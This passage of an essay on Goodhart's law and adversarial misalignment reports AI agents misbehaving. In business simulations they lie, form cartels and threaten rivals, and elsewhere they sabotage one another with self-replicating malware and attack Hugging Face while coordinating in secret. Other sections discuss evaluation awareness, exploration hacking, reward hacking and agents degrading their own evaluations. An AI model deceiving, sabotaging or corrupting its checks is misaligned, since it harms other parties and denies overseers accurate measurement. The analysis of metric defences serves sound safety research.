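In 2019 Manheim called the failures seen by then "minimally disruptive" and attributed this to the agents being rudimentary. He expected agents with better models of their opponents to exploit simple agents. AI agents have since become far more capable, and some have treated one another badly, though rarely in quite the way he described.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes Vending Bench Arena, a test in which AI models run competing businesses. Anthropic's model Claude often lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained without either.

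Lying to a rival is input spoofing if the rival acts on the lie. For adversarial misalignment, Claude would have had to work out how a rival made its decisions and then create conditions in which the rival's own rule failed, but Anderson didn't describe anything that specific.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave Claude agents conflicting goals by having them convert the same shared codebase into different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. They attacked their rivals' ability to act, which is much cruder than steering a rival's choices.

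In other incidents, being in a group made agents behave worse, but no agent exploited another's metric. During a test in 2026, agents from OpenAI attacked the company Hugging Face and shared their methods on a hidden message board. Anderson quoted one agent that justified continuing by saying that its peers were doing the same. Anthropic (2026) found that teams of AI agents with a common goal reach solutions that are less ethical but more effective.

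Anderson also described a kind of training that could produce a closer match. Developers might give several agents a joint task and reward each for its apparent contribution. An agent could then raise its reward by claiming credit for the others' work, or by disguising its own so that they couldn't claim it. This would start as a Cobra effect, because the developers would supply both the metric and the motive. But an agent that learned how credit was assigned could also use that knowledge against the other agents.

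## How a regulator can defend its metric, and how well that works

The exploit works when the agent learns the metric, shapes the options and leaves the regulator to choose among them. A regulator can interfere at any of these points by hiding its metric, using one that is hard to fake, or changing how strongly it selects. Each defence has a drawback, and there is little field evidence on how well they work.

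### Hiding the metric

An agent that doesn't know the metric can't prepare for it. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant suggested keeping metrics secret, for example by not telling employees how their employer evaluates them. He thought this might work against ordinary adversaries but probably not against superintelligent ones.

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) explains that secrecy has limits even among people. People still need to understand the goal. For example, a student who doesn't know the subject of an exam has no reason to study anything in particular. The metric must also be hard to guess, and it becomes easier to guess each time people see who gets rewarded. Secrecy therefore suits metrics that the regulator uses once and then replaces, such as exam questions. Even then, the officials who know the metric may leak it.

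*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) models another reason why secrecy may fail. Suppose a lender scores borrowers on how they use their phones and adds b points for each call. Making d extra calls takes a borrower ½cd² of effort, where c measures how hard calls are to fake. She gains most by making b/c extra calls. If she doesn't know b but her guesses are right on average, she makes the same number of extra calls on average, so secrecy doesn't help the lender. But if she dislikes risk, she will manipulate less, because she doesn't know how much the extra calls will raise her score.

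Secrecy also helps when people guess the rule wrongly, which they often do. In an experiment in Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues paid people to use their phones as, for example, a high earner would. When participants didn't know the rule, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they did. However, each challenge lasted a week, and nobody who had seen the rule for a trait later faced a hidden rule for the same trait, so the experiment shows how much secrecy helps while a rule stays secret, but not how long that would last.

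Some regulators can't keep their rules secret. European data protection law, for example, requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems that use their data.

### When AI models recognise a test

AI developers can hide their test questions, but a model may still detect that it is being tested. This is called *evaluation awareness*, and recent models often show it. It could be enough for a treacherous turn, because a system trying to get through selection doesn't need the exact scoring rule if it can predict roughly what its developers are looking for and when they are testing it.

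The models that Gao and colleagues used in 2022 were too weak for such strategies, but developers can no longer assume that their models are. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for instance, could coordinate in secret. In 2026, researchers studied exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain behaviours during training and so influences what it learns.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it believes are real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises three tests in four, its developers will measure a rate of 5%. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce the random error in that estimate but would not bring it closer to 20%.

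Some models behave worse when they notice a test, so a test can also underestimate how well a model behaves elsewhere. Adversarial misalignment doesn't explain this well, since an agent trying to pass would want to look good. The model may instead be treating an obviously artificial scenario as a game in which nobody gets hurt.

Recognising a test is weak evidence that a model has a hidden goal, because the model may notice that a scenario is contrived, say so, and still behave as it would anywhere else. To show adversarial misalignment, researchers would need evidence that the model changed its behaviour because of the test, and did so to protect a goal its developers would have selected against.

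### Random, diverse and late-chosen metrics

A regulator that can't keep its metric secret for long can still avoid giving the agent a fixed target. Manheim recommended combining several measures, choosing among them at random, or deciding the details after the agent has acted.

The hiring example shows how differently these defences can perform. The recruiter expects the employer to hire on interviews, so she lists only charming friends and awkward strangers. Suppose the employer also has a work test she doesn't know about. Its score is ability plus luck, and the luck is unrelated to charm. Ability, charm and luck can each be -1, 0 or 1, every combination is equally common, and the pass mark is 1.

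| How the employer hires | Friends among those hired | Average ability |
|---|---|---|
| Interview only | 100% | 0.50 |
| Candidates must pass both | 100% | 0.67 |
| Average of the two scores | 80% | 0.80 |
| Coin toss between the two | 75% | 0.58 |
| Work test only | 50% | 0.67 |

Requiring candidates to pass both the interview and the work test improves the staff and halves the number of friends who get jobs, but everyone hired is still a friend, because no awkward stranger passes the interview. Averaging the two scores produces the most able staff and lets in one stranger for every four friends. Only the work test on its own defeats her completely, because she prepared for the interview instead. If the employer used the work test every year, she would start listing friends who do well on it.

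Using more measures also means that people neglect less. A school judged only on reading and arithmetic has no incentive to teach science, art or physical education. But the regulator has to protect every measure it adds, and people may lose track of what matters. The measures also need to have different weaknesses. As Manheim pointed out, testing pupils in more subjects achieves little if they cheat on all the tests, and it takes up more class time.

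Randomizing the weights in a metric makes gaming less rewarding, but random weights will fit the goal less well than weights the regulator chose to reflect each measure's importance. Randomization can also seem unfair, because people who did equally good work may get different rewards. And if people can't tell what will count, they may put in less effort.

If the regulator chooses its metric after seeing the results, it can ignore or punish any gaming it finds. The final rule can still be simple enough for everyone to understand. However, whoever chooses the metric can favour friends, or pick one that justifies a decision already made. The employer would be protected from the dishonest recruiter, but someone in his own office would have the same opportunity to cheat.

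Manheim suggested limiting this discretion by announcing a set of measures in advance and deciding afterwards only which to drop or how to weight them. An outsider could make that decision. People would still have to wait to find out how they had done, which weakens the incentive. His paper is a design guide and doesn't measure how much gaming any of these methods prevents.

### A rule that expects gaming

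Björkegren and colleagues took the opposite approach to secrecy. They assumed that people would learn the rule, and designed it to work anyway.

A standard statistical method chooses the weights that best fit people's ordinary behaviour. Theirs chooses the weights that best fit how people will behave once the rule rewards them. For a single behaviour, it finds the a and b that minimise the average of

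(y − a − b(x + b/c))²

Here y is the decision the regulator would make if it knew the truth about a person, x is that person's natural behaviour, and b/c is the manipulation the rule will cause. A behaviour that is easy to fake has a low c, so it usually gets less weight.

Gaming makes the rule less accurate when some people find faking easier than others. Their scores rise more, so a high score may reflect skill at gaming rather than the trait the rule is supposed to detect. If everyone made five extra calls, the regulator could lower a to compensate and lose no accuracy.

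The Kenyan experiment tested this with 1,557 people, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated those that Kenyan lenders use to judge borrowers. The researchers first paid participants varying amounts for single behaviours, such as sending texts, to find out how hard each was to fake. The estimated cost c was about 14 times higher for making calls than for sending texts.

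Accounting for these costs changed the rule for detecting high earners. The standard rule paid 0.625 cents for each call a person made and deducted 0.395 cents for each text they sent. The new rule paid 0.542 cents per call and deducted only 0.107 cents per text. By the formula b/c, a typical participant would send about 11 fewer texts a week under the standard rule and about three fewer under the new one.

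The researchers then offered people up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they were high earners, intelligent and so on. They showed some participants the rule and hid it from others. The table gives the typical error across all traits, the gap between what a rule paid people and what it should have paid them.

| Rule | Error when hidden | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
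| Built to expect gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure made the standard rule's error 23% larger. Björkegren and colleagues report that the new rule's error when disclosed was 9.3% larger than the standard rule's when hidden. The figure was about 8% in a 2020 version of the paper. This is the right comparison for a regulator deciding whether to give up secrecy and switch methods. Disclosure made the new rule's own error 11% larger.

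The 9.3% advantage is real but imprecisely estimated, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules was not statistically significant. Phone use was also a poor predictor to begin with, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence.

Running an experiment to measure costs is expensive, so the researchers also asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The guesses were not very accurate (the correlation between guessed and measured costs was 0.30), but they may still be useful. An August 2026 appendix (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* reports simulations of disclosed rules based on the guesses. Guessed costs achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that measured costs did when predicting income, but none of it when predicting intelligence.

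A simpler defence is to drop every behaviour that is easy to fake, but this throws away useful information. The phone's average battery level, for example, was easy to manipulate but also one of the best predictors. Many regulators instead wait for gaming and then revise the rule, as LMArena did. In Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, repeated revision nearly matched their method after about four rounds, then got worse. When the rule was predicting intelligence, repeated revision eventually did worse than never revising.

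In the 2018 terminology, this experiment is closer to a Cobra effect than to adversarial misalignment, because the researchers gave people the motive to look like high earners. Its basic lesson, that a measure deserves less weight if it is easy to fake, still applies to an agent with its own motive.

But the method requires knowing how much an agent gains by faking, as well as how hard it is to fake. The researchers knew the gain because they set the payments, whereas an employer doesn't know how much a recruiter wants to place her friends. The recruiter also doesn't fake anything. Her scheme requires her to give up the candidates she discards, and the employer would miss that loss if he only studied how hard it is to fake an interview.

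### Optimising less, or much harder

Many metrics fail under heavy optimisation, so a regulator might optimise less by *satisficing*, which means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. One version for AI systems, the quantilizer, picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of the available actions. Manheim argued in 2019 that satisficing can keep a system from over-optimising by accident or exploiting others, but does not stop other agents from exploiting the system.

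The employer in the original hiring example was already satisficing, since he took everyone who reached the pass mark. Lowering the pass mark from 1 to 0 reduces the share of friends among his hires from 100% to 75%, but it also reduces the average ability of all his hires from 1/2 to 1/4. He can remove the recruiter's influence only by hiring everyone on her list.

A limit can also become a target. Regulators cap the hours that airline crews may work. In an example Manheim took from Steven Shorrock, airlines that had to log those hours began scheduling crews as close to the cap as possible, which may have left crews more overworked than before.

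Garrabrant suggests in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that a regulator could choose a very simple metric and optimise it so hard that adversaries have little or no control over the result. In a complicated search for a plan to reach Mars, for example, an adversary within the search might propose building a superintelligence that gets people there but also kills them. If the metric is simply how soon they arrive, a plan that includes building a superintelligence may take longer and lose to one that doesn't.

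He stressed that this was not a good plan and added, "it is just all I have". The fastest route to Mars would probably involve acceleration that humans can't survive and nanobots that never switch off, so a traveller who avoided the adversary would still die of an extremal effect.

Selecting harder also works only if the adversary's interference lowers the score. A search for the fastest plan might reject one that involves building a superintelligence, because that takes time. But being the recruiter's friend doesn't lower anyone's interview score, so selecting harder on interviews would not remove her friends.

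### When the agent attacks the evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that better measurement will always leave gaps. In their model, an AI agent divides limited effort among many qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent responds partly to the score and partly to what its developers value, so it puts less effort into the unmeasured qualities than the developers would like.

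Suppose two qualities matter equally, each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation measures only one. An agent that gives equal weight to the score and to its developers' goal will spend 80% of its effort on the measured quality, although the developers would prefer an even split. The agent does this simply by responding to its evaluation, without needing a hidden plan.

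The gap can widen when agents use tools, because tools that work well separately may work badly together. If every tool and every pair of tools needs its own check, ten tools require 55 checks and a hundred require 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool would cover 91% of the checks for ten tools but only 10% for a hundred. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since one check of the finished work could catch many bad combinations.

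Wang and Huang propose estimating how strongly an agent responds to the score by comparing its behaviour with and without an evaluation. Evaluation awareness makes this harder, because developers have to observe the agent in both cases. If the agent realises that they are watching it even without an evaluation, it may behave as it does during one.

All of this assumes that the agent leaves the evaluation intact. Wang and Huang conjecture that, beyond some level of capability, agents will switch from gaming the evaluation (the Goodhart regime) to degrading it (the Campbell regime). They connect this switch to the treacherous turn, but only partially analyze it formally.

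A new check closes a gap in the Goodhart regime, but in the Campbell regime the agent can corrupt the new check too, so better measurement may not keep up with the agent. Hiding the metric or changing its weights would not help much either if the agent could alter the scores directly.
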